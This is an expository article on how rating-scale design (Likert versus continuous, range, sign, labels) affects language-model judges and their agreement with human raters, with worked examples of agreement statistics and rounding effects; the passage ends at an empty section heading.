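# Continuous and Likert scales for language-model judges: granularity and agreement with human raters

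## Rating scales and how a language model fills them in

People who build or study language models have to grade many texts, such as summaries, translations, chatbot answers and online comments. Human raters are slow and cost money, so a language model, called a *judge*, now often does the grading. The judge receives a prompt containing the text, the criteria and the range of allowed scores, and it answers with a score.

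Suppose a language-model judge scores a short news summary that covers the main events but gets one date wrong. Given three different prompts, it answers 4 on a scale of whole numbers from 1 to 5, 8 on a scale from 0 to 10 that allows decimals, and 85 on a scale from 0 to 100. The numbers alone don't show whether these scores express the same judgment of the summary. Anyone comparing the judge with human raters, or with a second judge on another scale, has to work that out, and the usual question of whether a scale is continuous or Likert is too coarse to settle it.

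### Likert-type and continuous scales

A Likert-type scale is a short series of ordered whole numbers, usually 1 to 5, often with a verbal label for each point. On a continuous scale, the rater may give any number between the bounds, including decimals. By these definitions, the 1–5 prompt is Likert-type and the 0–10 prompt is continuous. The 0–100 prompt is harder to classify. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022), a study of how people rate machine-written text, describes a Likert scale as whole numbers from 1 to some maximum, usually 5, and a continuous scale as running from 0 to some maximum, usually 100. Many readers use the terms this way, and under that usage a 0–100 scale counts as continuous even if every answer is a whole number.

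The word "Likert" has also changed meaning. The psychologist Rensis Likert, who introduced the method in 1932, asked people how far they approved of each of several statements and added up the answers. Each statement was an item, and the total was the scale. Eight five-point items give totals from 8 to 40, which is 33 different scores, and one careless answer can shift the total by at most four points. A language-model judge's "Likert score" is usually the answer to a single item, so it lacks both the finer range of scores and the protection against one careless answer.

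Some prompts come closer to Likert's design. Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, tested a prompt that has the model score a news text on five aspects of political leaning, including economic policy and social values, before it gives a final score. But the final score must be an overall judgement rather than a plain average of the five, so it is still a single item.

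### Order and distance

Psychologists have long disagreed about whether such scores may be averaged. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, classified scales by what their numbers preserve. The numbers on an ordinal scale show only order. His classic example is mineral hardness, where harder minerals get higher numbers and any renumbering that keeps the order would work as well. On an interval scale, equal differences in the numbers represent equal differences in the quantity measured. Temperature in Celsius is an interval scale, and converting it to Fahrenheit with a formula of the form x′ = ax + b keeps equal differences equal.

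Averaging scores from 1 to 5 assumes that every step on the scale is the same size. Suppose two summarising systems each write two summaries, and the judge gives the first system 4 and 4 and the second 3 and 5. Both average 4. But if the top label is "excellent" and the judge reserves it for texts far above "good", 7 might be a fairer number for it than 5. With that change, the order of the four summaries stays the same, but the second system averages 5 and ranks higher. The ratings alone don't show which spacing is right.

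Stevens wrote that means on an ordinal scale are wrong to the extent that the steps are unequal, but he conceded that they often lead to useful results and did not want to ban them. Some statisticians reject the framework itself. Almost fifty years later, Velleman and Wilkinson complained in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* that people who apply it still ignored the early criticisms of it and decades of later work on data analysis.

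Researchers who evaluate generated text usually average the ratings without justifying the assumption that the scale's steps are equal. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky cite a survey in which 31 of 38 papers with Likert scales treated the steps as equal, and only one gave a reason. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a review of evaluation practice, puts the figure at 68 of 85 papers for rating scales and Likert scales together. It adds that treating ordinal data as interval data makes statistical tests less able to detect real differences, and that most human evaluations are already too small to detect slight ones. The problem matters when average scores decide which system is better, but it hardly arises for someone who only wants to know which of two texts the judge rates higher.

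### The choices behind the name

Whoever writes a judge prompt decides whether to allow decimals, what range to use, whether the range includes negative numbers, which points get a verbal label, and how to compute the final score from the model's output. The terms "continuous" and "Likert" each suggest a particular combination of these choices, but each choice can be made independently.

Jo and colleagues crossed two formats (decimals or whole numbers only) with four lengths (3, 5, 11 and 21 points) and with signed and unsigned versions, which makes sixteen scales. Their set includes a continuous scale from 1 to 5 and a whole-number scale from 0 to 20, so both formats appear with short and long ranges. The signed version of the 1 to 5 scale runs from −2 to +2. It has the same five points, but survey research suggests that people read a negative number as the presence of an opposite quality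 and a low positive number as the absence of the quality being rated.

Both whole-number and decimal scales can have verbal labels. In the whole-number prompts for political leaning, the five-point version labels every point, from "far left" to "far right", while the eleven-point version spreads seven labels over eleven numbers. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a decimal scale for chatbot answers, in which scores from 3.1 to 4.0 mean "good" and scores from 4.1 to 5.0 mean "excellent".

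That study also shows how the names mislead. Li and colleagues had people and models rate the same texts on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, and their rules permitted fractions on all three. All three scales are therefore continuous by the definitions above, and the comparison concerns their range, though a reader who sees 0–5 set against 0–100 will probably think of Likert against continuous. The prompts make this a little less clear. In the prompt for rating summaries, Li and colleagues expressly permit decimals and give 3.5 as an example. In the one for judging whether two sentences mean the same, they ask for "only a single number" and don't mention decimals, which a model could easily interpret as a request for a whole number.

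Most prompts that ask for a score "from 0 to 100" get whole numbers in reply, so the scale is continuous in name only and offers 101 different scores. A scale from 0 to 10 with one decimal place has the same granularity, which is the number of different scores a scale allows. A judge may not use all of them. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) report in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* that models on a 0–100 scale often pick multiples of 5 or 10, a pattern known as heaping. A judge that used only multiples of 5 would have 21 scores, and one that used only multiples of 10 would have 11.

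### How the number comes out

A language model writes its answer in units of text called tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark, a digit or a short group of digits. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and what it has written so far. The software then picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It may always pick the most probable token or draw one at random according to the probabilities.

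For the news summary on the 1–5 scale, the probabilities might be 0.15 for "3", 0.60 for "4" and 0.25 for "5", ignoring a small remainder. If the software takes the most probable token, the judge answers 4 every time. If it samples at random, the same prompt and summary will produce a 5 about one time in four. Either way, the output is a single token, which doesn't show that 5 was more probable than 3. Someone with access to the probabilities can keep that information by using them to compute a weighted average, which here is 4.1. This score is fractional even though the scale permits only whole numbers, which is one more reason to distinguish the scale in the prompt from the way the final score is computed.

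A model writes a decimal score the same way it writes a whole number, by choosing tokens from its vocabulary. To answer 7.5, it typically chooses "7", then a decimal point, then "5", so even a "continuous" score is a string of characters rather than a point marked on a line. Some judges write out their reasoning before they answer. The score then also depends on that reasoning, but the model still generates it token by token.

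Some models store 85 as one token, and others write it as "8" followed by "5". Licht and colleagues kept their scale to 1–9 so that a single token would hold the whole answer in every model they tested. In a model that splits numbers, the probability of "8" as the first token covers scores such as 8, 80, 85 and 87 together, and a "1" could be the start of 1, 15 or 100. Such a model generates the second digit only after the first is fixed, so reading probabilities on a 0–100 scale takes two or three steps, while a 1–5 scale needs one.

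### Putting scores on a common range

To compare scores from different scales, researchers usually map them onto the range from 0 to 1. If r is the score the judge gave, a the lowest score on the scale and b the highest, the normalised score z is

z = (r − a) / (b − a)

Dividing a rating by the scale's maximum normalizes it correctly only if the scale starts at 0. It is easy to forget the minimum and do the same on scales that start at 1 or below zero.

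| Score | Divided by the maximum | Normalised |
|---|---|---|
| 4 on 1 to 5 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| +1 on −2 to +2 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 8 on 0 to 10 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 85 on 0 to 100 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

A score of 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 lies three quarters of the way from the lowest score to the highest, even though "four out of five" sounds the same as "eight out of ten". Rescaled this way, the three answers about the news summary are 0.75, 0.80 and 0.85.

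Part of that spread may come from rounding. The whole numbers from 1 to 5 normalise to 0, 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 1, so the judge given the first prompt could not answer 0.80. With decimals it could have written 4.2. Even a perfectly consistent judge that rounded to the nearest point on a five-point scale would be off by up to 0.125, so a comparison across scales mixes rounding error with any real change in the judge's behaviour.

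The formula has the same form as the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit. It shifts and stretches the scale but keeps the relative spacing of the points, so it cannot turn an ordinal scale into an interval one. Jo and colleagues class Likert-type scales as ordinal because nothing guarantees equal distances between the points. Yet their main measure averages the differences between normalised scores, which assumes equal distances, though it is hard to see how else they could have compared sixteen scales.

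### Fine and coarse scales

The argument for a finer scale is that it separates texts that a coarse one scores the same. *Beyond correlation* (2024), a paper on measuring judges against human raters, points out that if a judge rates 100 texts from 1 to 5, at least 20 must share a score. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky show that a coarse scale can also reverse the ranking of two systems. Suppose a rater's private opinion is a number between 0 and 5, and the rater rounds it up to the next whole point. If one system's two summaries are worth 2.9 each and another's are worth 2.1 and 3.1, the first system has the higher average, 2.9 to 2.6. After rounding, the first system has two 3s and the second has a 3 and a 4, so the second has the higher average, 3.5 to 3.

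Rounding can reverse a ranking in this way only if the true gap between the systems (here 0.3) is smaller than the difference in how much rounding adds to each (0.9 against 0.1). Rounding always adds less than a full point, so only systems of similar quality are at risk, but a new system is often only slightly better than the last. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend continuous scales for human raters partly for this reason. Their proof assumes that the rater has an opinion finer than the scale, which seems reasonable for people, at least up to a point, but needs testing for a language model.

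A coarse scale has the advantage that raters can agree on what each point means. For example, 4 can stand for "accurate apart from one minor slip", and a prompt can include that description for the judge to apply. Nobody writes a description for each of the 101 points on a 0–100 scale, so each rater has to decide how 83 differs from 84. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky themselves warn that on such a scale one person may score everything between 0 and 10 and another between 90 and 100. Jo and colleagues review studies of human respondents that compared the two formats. These studies found no consistent advantage in reliability or validity for either one, although people tended to rate the same things differently on each.

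## Collecting human ratings and measuring agreement with them

To check whether a judge can replace human raters, researchers need to have people rate a sample of the texts and choose a statistic to compare their scores with the judge's. How they collect the ratings and which statistic they choose can both change which judge looks best. The human raters and the judge can use different scales.

### How many points people can use

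Preston and Colman (2000), in *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, asked 149 people, most of them undergraduates, to rate a shop or restaurant they had visited. Each person first gave the place an overall mark from 0 to 100. They then rated five aspects of the service, such as promptness and range of choice, on each of eleven scales, one for each length from 2 to 11 points and one from 0 to 100. One to three weeks later, 129 of them filled in the questionnaire again. The table gives the results for seven of the scales.

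| Points on the scale | Correlation with the same people's later ratings | Correlation with the overall mark | How well it let people express their feelings (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 40 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 64 |
| 7 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 69 |
| 9 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 73 |
| 11 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 73 |
| 101 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 79 |

Preston and Colman recommend 7, 9 or 10 points and think the popularity of five-point scales is less justified. Their data give clearer evidence about very short scales than about five-point scales. In the retest, the five-point scale did not differ significantly from any other, and none of the differences in the third column is significant. The 101-point scale was significantly less repeatable than the 8- and 9-point scales. Respondents found it the slowest and hardest to use, although they thought it expressed their feelings best.

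Two features of Preston and Colman's design limit how well their results apply to ratings of texts. First, the correlations with the overall mark use the total of five answers. A total has more possible values than a single answer (five two-point answers give six different totals), so the short scales probably did better than they would have with one question. Second, each person rated a place of their own choosing, so the study measures whether people agree with themselves, while the usual worry with texts is whether they agree with each other. On agreement between raters, Preston and Colman cite a 1985 simulation by Cicchetti and colleagues, in which agreement rose as scales increased to seven points and then hardly changed up to 100. Other work they review is harder to reconcile. Matell and Jacoby concluded in 1971 that two or three points are enough, while Garner suggested in 1960 that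 scales with more than twenty points carry the most information.

### Numbered points or a line

Instead of choosing from a longer list of numbers, raters can use a visual analogue scale, where they mark a position on an unnumbered line between two labelled ends. Software converts the position to a number, often from 0 to 100. Treiblmaier and Filzmoser (2011), in *Benefits from Using Continuous Rating Scales in Online Survey Research*, argue that such scales avoid the information loss of discrete answers and permit better statistical methods. However, their simulation is more about the methods than the scales. In it, 20% added noise severely distorts the classical estimates, while 10% does little harm.

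Direct comparisons of discrete and continuous scales have had mixed results. *Why Semantic Differentials in Web-Based Research Should Be Made from Visual Analogue Scales* reports a web experiment that randomly assigned people to a five-point scale or a line with 250 positions. People using the line adjusted their answers more often, which improved the data. Chyung, Swanson and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence‐Based Survey Design*, found advice against sliders in many studies, because people have trouble operating them and fewer respond. When Svensson (2000) had students rate how easily they could follow lectures, the discrete scale did better than the continuous one, but the continuous scale did better in a 2006 study of pain by ten Klooster and colleagues.

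In *Discrete vs. Continuous Rating Scales for Language Evaluation in NLP*, Belz and Kow (2011) compared the two kinds of scale on computer-generated language. Raters scored weather forecasts and short descriptions of images, either on seven labelled points or on an unnumbered line that the software read as 0 to 100. The systems' average scores correlated at about 0.95 between the two formats. For image descriptions, raters agreed more about fluency when using the line (0.68 against 0.64 on Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1) and more about how clearly the description identified the image when using the seven points (0.60 against 0.47). But when the same eight people repeated the line experiment, their agreement on clarity rose from 0.47 to 0.60, so repeating the experiment made as much difference as changing the format. Different people had used the two formats, which is another reason to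 doubt that the format caused the differences in agreement.

Belz and Kow concluded that lines are at least as good as numbered points and should be used more widely, partly because their raters strongly preferred them. Their conclusion is fair, but it is no reason to expect more reliable scores from lines. Using a line also doesn't establish whether equal distances mean equal differences in quality. In a later paper on pain ratings, Svensson and Lund say that data from every type of rating scale, including lines, are only ordinal.

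### Magnitude estimation and direct assessment

*RankME* (Novikova, Dušek and Rieser, 2018) reports a larger advantage for continuous ratings. The study used 100 outputs from each of three systems that turn structured data into sentences, and three crowd workers rated every output by each of three methods. The first was a six-point Likert-type scale. The second was magnitude estimation, in which the rater scores a sentence relative to a reference sentence with a fixed score, giving it double that score if it seems twice as good. The third was the paper's own method, RankME, which adds a ranking of all the outputs to magnitude estimation. The table shows agreement between raters, measured by the intraclass correlation, when workers rated each criterion in a separate task.

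| Criterion | Six points | Magnitude estimation | RankME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Overall quality | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Informativeness | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

It's hard to attribute these gains to continuous scales alone, because magnitude estimation also gives the rater a reference sentence and RankME lets the rater compare several outputs. How Novikova and colleagues divided the questions between tasks mattered even more. On the six-point scale, agreement on quality was 0.02 when workers rated all three criteria in one task and 0.41 when they rated them in separate tasks. For informativeness, the six-point scale had the lowest agreement in separate tasks but the highest in the single task, at 0.93 compared with 0.72 for RankME and 0.59 for magnitude estimation.

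RankME suits competitions between systems. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) used it to rate 20 systems and a baseline in a shared task. RankME is less convenient for checking a judge, because magnitude estimates have no upper limit and the formula for normalised scores needs one.

Machine translation researchers moved from ranking translations to scoring them on a 0–100 scale. Raters in their annual contest had ranked several translations at a time, and they agreed poorly. Between 2011 and 2014, chance-corrected agreement between raters was only 0.26 to 0.40 for some of the contests' data, and raters' agreement with their own earlier answers was 0.41 to 0.58. In *Can Machine Translation Systems be Evaluated by the Crowd Alone?*, Graham, Baldwin and colleagues instead showed crowd workers one translation per screen and had them rate it using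 a slider with 100 positions and no numbers, a method known as direct assessment.

Each batch of 100 translations included, as hidden checks, ten exact repeats and ten damaged copies of other translations in the batch, with words deleted or duplicated. A reliable worker should lower the score for a damaged copy by more than their scores for repeats vary. Graham and colleagues tested this statistically for each worker and discarded the work of everyone who failed, which removed between 27% and 65% of the batches, depending on the language and the criterion. They then standardised each remaining worker's scores by subtracting that worker's mean and dividing by their standard deviation. This gives identical scores to a harsh rater and a lenient one who put the translations in the same order, with the same relative gaps.

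The resulting system rankings were consistent with those of the original contest and separated more pairs of systems, but the study compared the continuous scale with ranking, not with a shorter scale. *Continuous Measurement Scales in Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Graham, Baldwin and colleagues, 2013) reported an earlier experiment in which chance-corrected agreement rose by up to 0.10 within raters and 0.14 between them, but these gains came from the quality control and standardisation that the fine scale made possible.

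Standardising scores removes the differences in level between raters, so standardised scores can't show whether the judge scores texts too high. If the judge's scores must match human scores as numbers, people and judge need the same verbal labels, which favours a short scale over an unlabelled line. If only the order of texts or systems matters, a slider with standardised scores is enough. Few studies have had the same people rate the same texts on several ranges, but one experiment from 2026 did so with twelve raters and three ranges.

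### Texts with more than one defensible rating

All these formats ask for a single answer, but some texts have more than one correct answer. A comment may be toxic if the reader takes it literally and harmless if it is a joke between friends. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, distinguish this from ordinary disagreement, because one rater may consider both "toxic" and "not toxic" correct. When the form allows only one answer, the rater has to pick, and people and models may pick differently even if they see the text the same way.

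Suppose 40% of raters answer "toxic" and 60% answer "not toxic". Everyone in the larger group may think "toxic" would be wrong, or half of them may think either answer is defensible, in which case 70% of all raters would accept "toxic". A moderator who removes every comment that most people could reasonably call toxic needs to know which is true, but can't tell from the raters' single answers. Guerdan and colleagues prove that no analysis of single answers can recover the full sets of acceptable answers unless the instructions tell raters what to do when several seem right.

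One study compared ways of choosing a judge on 11 rating tasks with nine commercial models. Judges chosen by the usual method, agreement with single answers, performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen using "response sets", in which a rater ticks every answer that could reasonably apply. In an earlier version of the study, with eight models, the model that ranked first as a judge of toxicity when measured with response sets ranked second to last when measured with single answers.

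These figures depend on how often someone who answered "no" would also have accepted "yes", which Guerdan and colleagues had to assume because the existing datasets contained only single answers from people. They tried a range of values taken from the models, which varied widely, from 0.10 to 0.53 for the fluency of summaries. If the true human value is below about 0.2, a good statistic on single answers does almost as well as response sets, but the human value is unknown for most tasks.

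They recommend writing instructions that settle such cases, for example by including a "maybe" option for texts where both answers are reasonable, and using response sets where that is impossible. If single answers already exist, it helps to collect both single answers and response sets for a small subset of texts. In their experiments, a subset of 100 texts worked nearly as well as collecting response sets for every text. If only single answers are available, they suggest comparing the whole distribution of human answers with the judge's, rather than the most common answer.

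The method works for a scale from 1 to 5, where a rater could tick both 3 and 4, but Guerdan and colleagues exclude continuous scales. On those, a rater who finds any score from 60 to 75 defensible still has to give one number. An obvious extension would be to ask for the lowest and highest acceptable scores, though this would mean more work for the raters.

### Statistics of agreement

Suppose people score five texts 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Judge A gives the same texts 3, 3, 4, 5 and 5, and Judge B gives them 1.2, 2.4, 2.2, 4.1 and 4.8. Judge A never ranks a text above one that people scored higher, but its scores are one point too high on average and include two ties. Judge B's scores are close to the human scores, but they reverse the order of the second and third texts.

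Pearson's correlation measures how nearly the two sets of scores fall on a straight line. With x for the human scores, y for the judge's, and a bar for the mean,

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²)

Pearson's correlation is 6/√(10 × 4) = 0.95 for judge A and 0.96 for judge B. Adding a constant offset to all of a judge's scores doesn't change the correlation, because the formula uses only distances from the mean. It treats tied scores like any others. Spearman's correlation applies the same formula to ranks, with tied texts sharing the average of the ranks they occupy. It is 0.95 for A and 0.90 for B.

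Kendall's tau looks at pairs of texts. Let C be the number of pairs that the judge and the humans put in the same order, D the number they put in opposite orders, and P the number of all pairs, here 10. Let Th and Tj be the numbers of pairs tied in the human scores and in the judge's scores. Then

tau-a = (C − D) / P

tau-b = (C − D) / √((P − Th)(P − Tj))

Of ten pairs of texts, judge A orders eight correctly and ties two, while judge B orders nine correctly and reverses one. Both have a tau-a of 0.80, because a tie lowers tau-a half as much as a reversal. Tau-b adjusts its denominator for ties, which raises A to 8/√(10 × 8) = 0.89 and leaves B at 0.80. This adjustment can favor ties over guesses. If judge B had tied the pair it reversed, its tau-b would have been 0.95, whereas ordering that pair by coin toss would have given 1 or 0.80, an average of 0.90. Tau-a would be 0.90 for the tie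 and would average 0.90 for the coin toss. Neither version is enough on its own to compare judges with very different numbers of ties.

Cohen's kappa was designed for categories. It compares the actual agreement with the agreement expected if the judge's scores had nothing to do with the texts. In its plain form, it treats a 4 for a human 5 as no better than a 1, a defect that Graham and colleagues point out. Judge A matches the human score exactly on one text in five, as chance would predict, and so has a kappa of zero. Weighted kappa counts larger misses more heavily. With the common quadratic weights,

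κ = 1 − O / E

where O is the average squared difference between the human score and the judge's score for the same text, and E is the average over every possible pairing of a human score with a judge's score. For judge A, O is 1.4 and E is 3.8, which gives 0.63. Kappa needs a fixed set of categories, so B's decimals have to go to the nearest whole number first, and B then scores 0.95. An offset lowers kappa.

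The intraclass correlation (ICC) exists in several forms. The one for absolute agreement, for single ratings by k raters of n texts, is

ICC = (MSR − MSE) / (MSR + (k − 1)·MSE + (k/n)·(MSC − MSE))

MSR, MSC and MSE are mean squares from an analysis of variance: MSR reflects differences between texts, MSC differences between the raters' average levels, and MSE whatever is left over. With one set of human scores and one judge, the formula simplifies to

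ICC = 2s(x,y) / (s²(x) + s²(y) + d² − s²(x − y)/n)

Here s(x,y) is the covariance of the two sets of scores, s² is a variance, and d is the difference between the two averages. Because the denominator includes d², a judge that is too generous has a lower ICC even if it ranks the texts perfectly. Judge A's ICC is 3/(2.5 + 1 + 1 − 0.1) = 0.68, and judge B's is 0.96. Subtracting one point from all of A's scores would raise its ICC to 0.88. With many texts, this two-rater ICC is nearly identical to quadratic weighted kappa.

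Normalised mean absolute error is the simplest measure. It averages the absolute differences between the normalised scores, so lower is better. Judge A's scores are off by 2, 1, 1, 1 and 0 points, an average of one point on a range of four, so its error is 0.25. Judge B's error is 0.085. The error can be low even for a judge that gives every text the same score. If people give five texts 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5, a judge that always answers 4 has an error of only 0.10, although its ICC is zero.

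| Statistic | Judge A | Judge B | Ties in the judge's scores | Constant offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 0.95 | 0.96 | No special treatment | No effect |
| Spearman | 0.95 | 0.90 | Tied texts share a rank | No effect |
| Kendall's tau-a | 0.80 | 0.80 | Each costs half a reversal | No effect |
| Kendall's tau-b | 0.89 | 0.80 | Partly excused | No effect |
| Weighted kappa | 0.63 | 0.95 (rounded) | No special treatment | Lowers it |
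| ICC, absolute agreement | 0.68 | 0.96 | No special treatment | Lowers it |
| Normalised error | 0.25 | 0.085 | No special treatment | Usually raises it |

Judge A does better on Spearman and tau-b, judge B does clearly better on the last three measures, and they are nearly tied on the other two. Five texts are far too few for a real comparison, but the measures would still favor different judges with five thousand texts if the judges scored in the same way. Rank agreement matters when the judge is used to pick the better of two texts, while absolute agreement matters when every text below 3 is rejected, since judge A would accept all five.

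### The cost of coarse scores

The same algebra shows how much a coarse scale costs. Suppose a rater has a precise opinion and rounds it to the nearest point on a scale with steps of width w. The rounding error lies between −w/2 and w/2. If every value in that interval is equally likely, the variance of the error is the average of its square,

(1/w) ∫ e² de = w²/12, with the integral running from −w/2 to w/2

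Let σ be the standard deviation of the unrounded opinions. If the error is unrelated to the opinion, the rounded scores have variance σ² + w²/12, and their covariance with the unrounded opinions is still σ². The correlation between the two is therefore

r = 1 / √(1 + w²/(12σ²))

The approximation gives an r of 0.96 when a step equals one standard deviation and 0.87 when it equals two. If opinions follow a bell curve, a step of one standard deviation spreads the texts over five points, with about 38% on the middle point, 24% on each neighbour and 7% at each end. A step of two standard deviations puts 68% of texts on the middle point and nearly all the rest on the two points beside it. The exact values of r for a bell curve are 0.95 and 0.86, so the approximation is good enough for planning.

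A five-point scale loses little information as long as the rater uses all five points. If a rater uses only two, each for half the texts, the scores have a correlation of 0.80 with the underlying opinion. If 90% of texts get one score and 10% the other, the correlation falls to 0.58. These correlations don't depend on how many points the scale offers. On a 0–100 scale, a rater who answers in multiples of 5 loses almost no information when opinions have a standard deviation of 20. If all the texts are good and the standard deviation is 2.5, the step between scores is twice the standard deviation, and the correlation falls to 0.87.

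Rounding also increases the number of texts needed to compare two averages with a given precision, because it increases the variance of the scores. Steps of one standard deviation require about 8% more texts, and steps of two require about 33% more. Based on a simulation of standard significance tests, *The reliability of parametric methods in the case of rating scales* (2023) recommends a similar increase, with samples about 25% larger for discrete scales than for continuous variables.

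Averaging several people's ratings recovers some of the detail lost when each person rounds to a whole number. Three raters on a five-point scale can produce 13 different averages, and people whose opinions fall near the boundary between two scores will often round in different directions. A judge that gives each text a single whole-number score can't recover detail this way.

### Unreliable ratings limit the correlation

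Random inconsistency in the ratings usually does more damage than rounding. The reliability of a set of scores is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between texts. Random errors make the scores more spread out but leave the covariance between humans and judge unchanged, so the correlation shrinks:

r(observed) = r(true) · √(Rh · Rj)

If the human ratings have reliability Rh, even a perfect judge that gives an item the same rating every time cannot be expected to correlate with them above √Rh. When Belz and Kow had the same people rate the same material twice, the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.59 to 0.70. Taken as reliabilities, these figures limit the correlation between a judge and one such person to 0.77 to 0.84, well below the 0.96 that rounding to five well-used points would allow.

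Disagreement between people lowers the limit further. If the agreement figures of Novikova and colleagues for naturalness describe a single person's ratings, the limit is √0.12 = 0.35 with six points and √0.42 = 0.65 with RankME. More raters help. The average of m people's ratings has the reliability

Rm = mR / (1 + (m − 1)R)

so three RankME raters would raise the limit for naturalness to 0.83. Ten raters with the six-point scale would reach only 0.76. For a fixed budget, then, a clearer task may be worth more than extra people, and both are probably worth more than a finer scale.

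*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) found that language-model judges are often inconsistent too, giving the same text different ratings when they rate it again. If a judge with a reliability of 0.8 were compared with the three RankME raters (reliability 0.68), the limit on their correlation would drop from 0.83 to 0.74.

Some researchers divide the observed correlation between human and judge ratings by √(Rh · Rj), where Rh and Rj are the reliabilities of the two sets of ratings, to estimate what the correlation would be without noise. The result can exceed 1 when the reliability estimate is too low, and the method assumes that human and judge errors are unrelated. If humans and judges both reward long answers regardless of content, this shared bias raises the correlation, and no correction will reveal it. The formula also counts every disagreement between people as error, including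 cases where Guerdan and colleagues would call both ratings right.

When two judges are compared with the same human ratings, unreliability in those ratings reduces both correlations by the same factor. With a human reliability of 0.25, true correlations of 0.90 and 0.80 become 0.45 and 0.40. The better judge should still have the higher correlation, but the gap is half as large, and it takes many more texts to show that it isn't due to chance.

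## Wording the scale: decimals or whole numbers, range, sign and labels

A judge's score depends on both the text and the scale in the prompt. Researchers can measure the scale's effect by having one model rate the same texts several times, changing only the scale. Jo and colleagues did this with the sixteen scales described earlier. Their models rated 1,700 sentences from US news outlets for political leaning, 5,000 film reviews for sentiment and 5,000 online comments for toxicity.

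The five models used were GPT 5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, Qwen3.8 27B, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM 5.3 Flash. None was among the strongest available at the time. Each model was run with two prompts. The zero-shot prompt names the quality to rate but gives no detailed criteria or examples. The rubric prompt describes low, middle and high evidence for each of several aspects, and asks for a score on each aspect before the final score.

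### One change at a time

Forty pairs of the sixteen scales differ in a single feature: eight in format (decimals or whole numbers), 24 in range and eight in sign. For each pair, Jo and colleagues calculated two measures of scale sensitivity, which is how much a judge's scores change when only the scale in the prompt changes. The mean shift is the average absolute difference between a text's normalised scores z₁ and z₂ on the two scales, over N texts:

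mean shift = (1/N) Σ |z₁ − z₂|

For the other measure, they divided the normalised range into equal thirds (low, middle and high) and counted the texts that changed category. The two measures can give different results. For example, a comment whose score rises from 0.30 to 0.36 goes from "not toxic" to "moderately toxic", while one whose score rises from 0.70 to 0.95 stays in the top category.

| Feature changed | Mean shift | Texts that change category |
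|---|---|---|
| Format | 0.098 | 19.2% |
| Range | 0.098 | 18.2% |
| Sign | 0.085 | 20.3% |

A typical change therefore moves a score by about a tenth of the range and puts one text in five into a different category. Depending on the feature, 29% to 40% of the online comments changed category, compared with 13% to 15% of the news sentences and 8% to 10% of the film reviews. The film reviews probably changed category less often partly because most of them had clearly low or clearly high scores, far from the boundaries, so a moderate shift left them in the same category.

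Rubrics made almost no difference, and the averages for each feature stayed within 0.007 of the zero-shot prompt's. If vague criteria caused the sensitivity, rubrics should have reduced it. It probably arises instead when the model turns its judgement into a number. But the rubrics didn't describe every number on the scale, so such descriptions might still help.

Extra reasoning reduced these shifts only slightly. When Jo and colleagues raised the three open models from their lowest to their highest reasoning level, the mean shift fell by 0.009 for format, 0.006 for range and 0.016 for sign. For Qwen3.8 27B, however, changing the range moved more texts into another category at the highest reasoning level (22.0%) than at the lowest (19.1%).

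### How much rounding can explain

Changing the format shifted scores by 0.146 on a three-point scale but only 0.078 on a 21-point scale. Rounding would produce the same pattern, but Jo and colleagues don't calculate how much of the shift rounding accounts for.

Take again a perfectly consistent judge, which gives its exact opinion on a decimal scale and rounds it on a whole-number scale. With k points, neighbouring points are 1/(k − 1) apart on the normalised range. An opinion is at most half that distance from the nearest point and, if opinions are spread evenly, a quarter of it on average:

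shift from rounding = 1 / (4(k − 1))

Rounding also moves some texts into another category. On a three-point scale, the judge rounds everything between 0.25 and 0.75 to the midpoint, so texts with opinions from 0.25 to 0.33 or from 0.67 to 0.75 change category. If opinions are spread evenly, this affects one text in six. In the table, only the shifts in the fourth column come from the experiment.

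| Points | Shift from rounding, even spread | Largest possible shift from rounding | Shift in the experiment | Category changes from rounding, even spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.146 | 16.7% |
| 5 | 0.063 | 0.125 | about 0.084 (average of 5 and 11) | 8.3% |
| 11 | 0.025 | 0.05 | about 0.084 (average of 5 and 11) | 3.3% |
| 21 | 0.0125 | 0.025 | 0.078 | 1.7% |

Rounding could explain most of the shift on a three-point scale, but no more than about a third on a 21-point scale, however the scores are spread. The category changes also suggest that something besides rounding is involved. In the experiment they stayed between 18.2% and 20.1% at every scale length, while rounding alone would cause hardly any on the longest scale. Even on short scales, the calculation shows only how much rounding could contribute. Its actual effect may be smaller because the models' scores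 bunch at the midpoint and at whole numbers, and a decimal score of exactly 2 doesn't change when rounded to a whole number.

Rounding also makes a scale's range appear to affect scores more than it does. Scores shifted by an average of 0.128 between whole-number scales of different lengths, compared with 0.068 between decimal scales. If opinions were evenly spread, rounding alone would shift scores by about 0.087 between the whole-number scales and not at all between the decimal ones.

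Labels may account for some of the remaining shift on long scales. The decimal prompts label only the low end, the middle and the high end. On long scales, the whole-number prompts also label points in between, and the 21-point prompt for political leaning has nine labels. Switching formats on a long scale therefore also changes the labels. The two formats have the same labels only on three-point scales.

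### Scale effects and random variation

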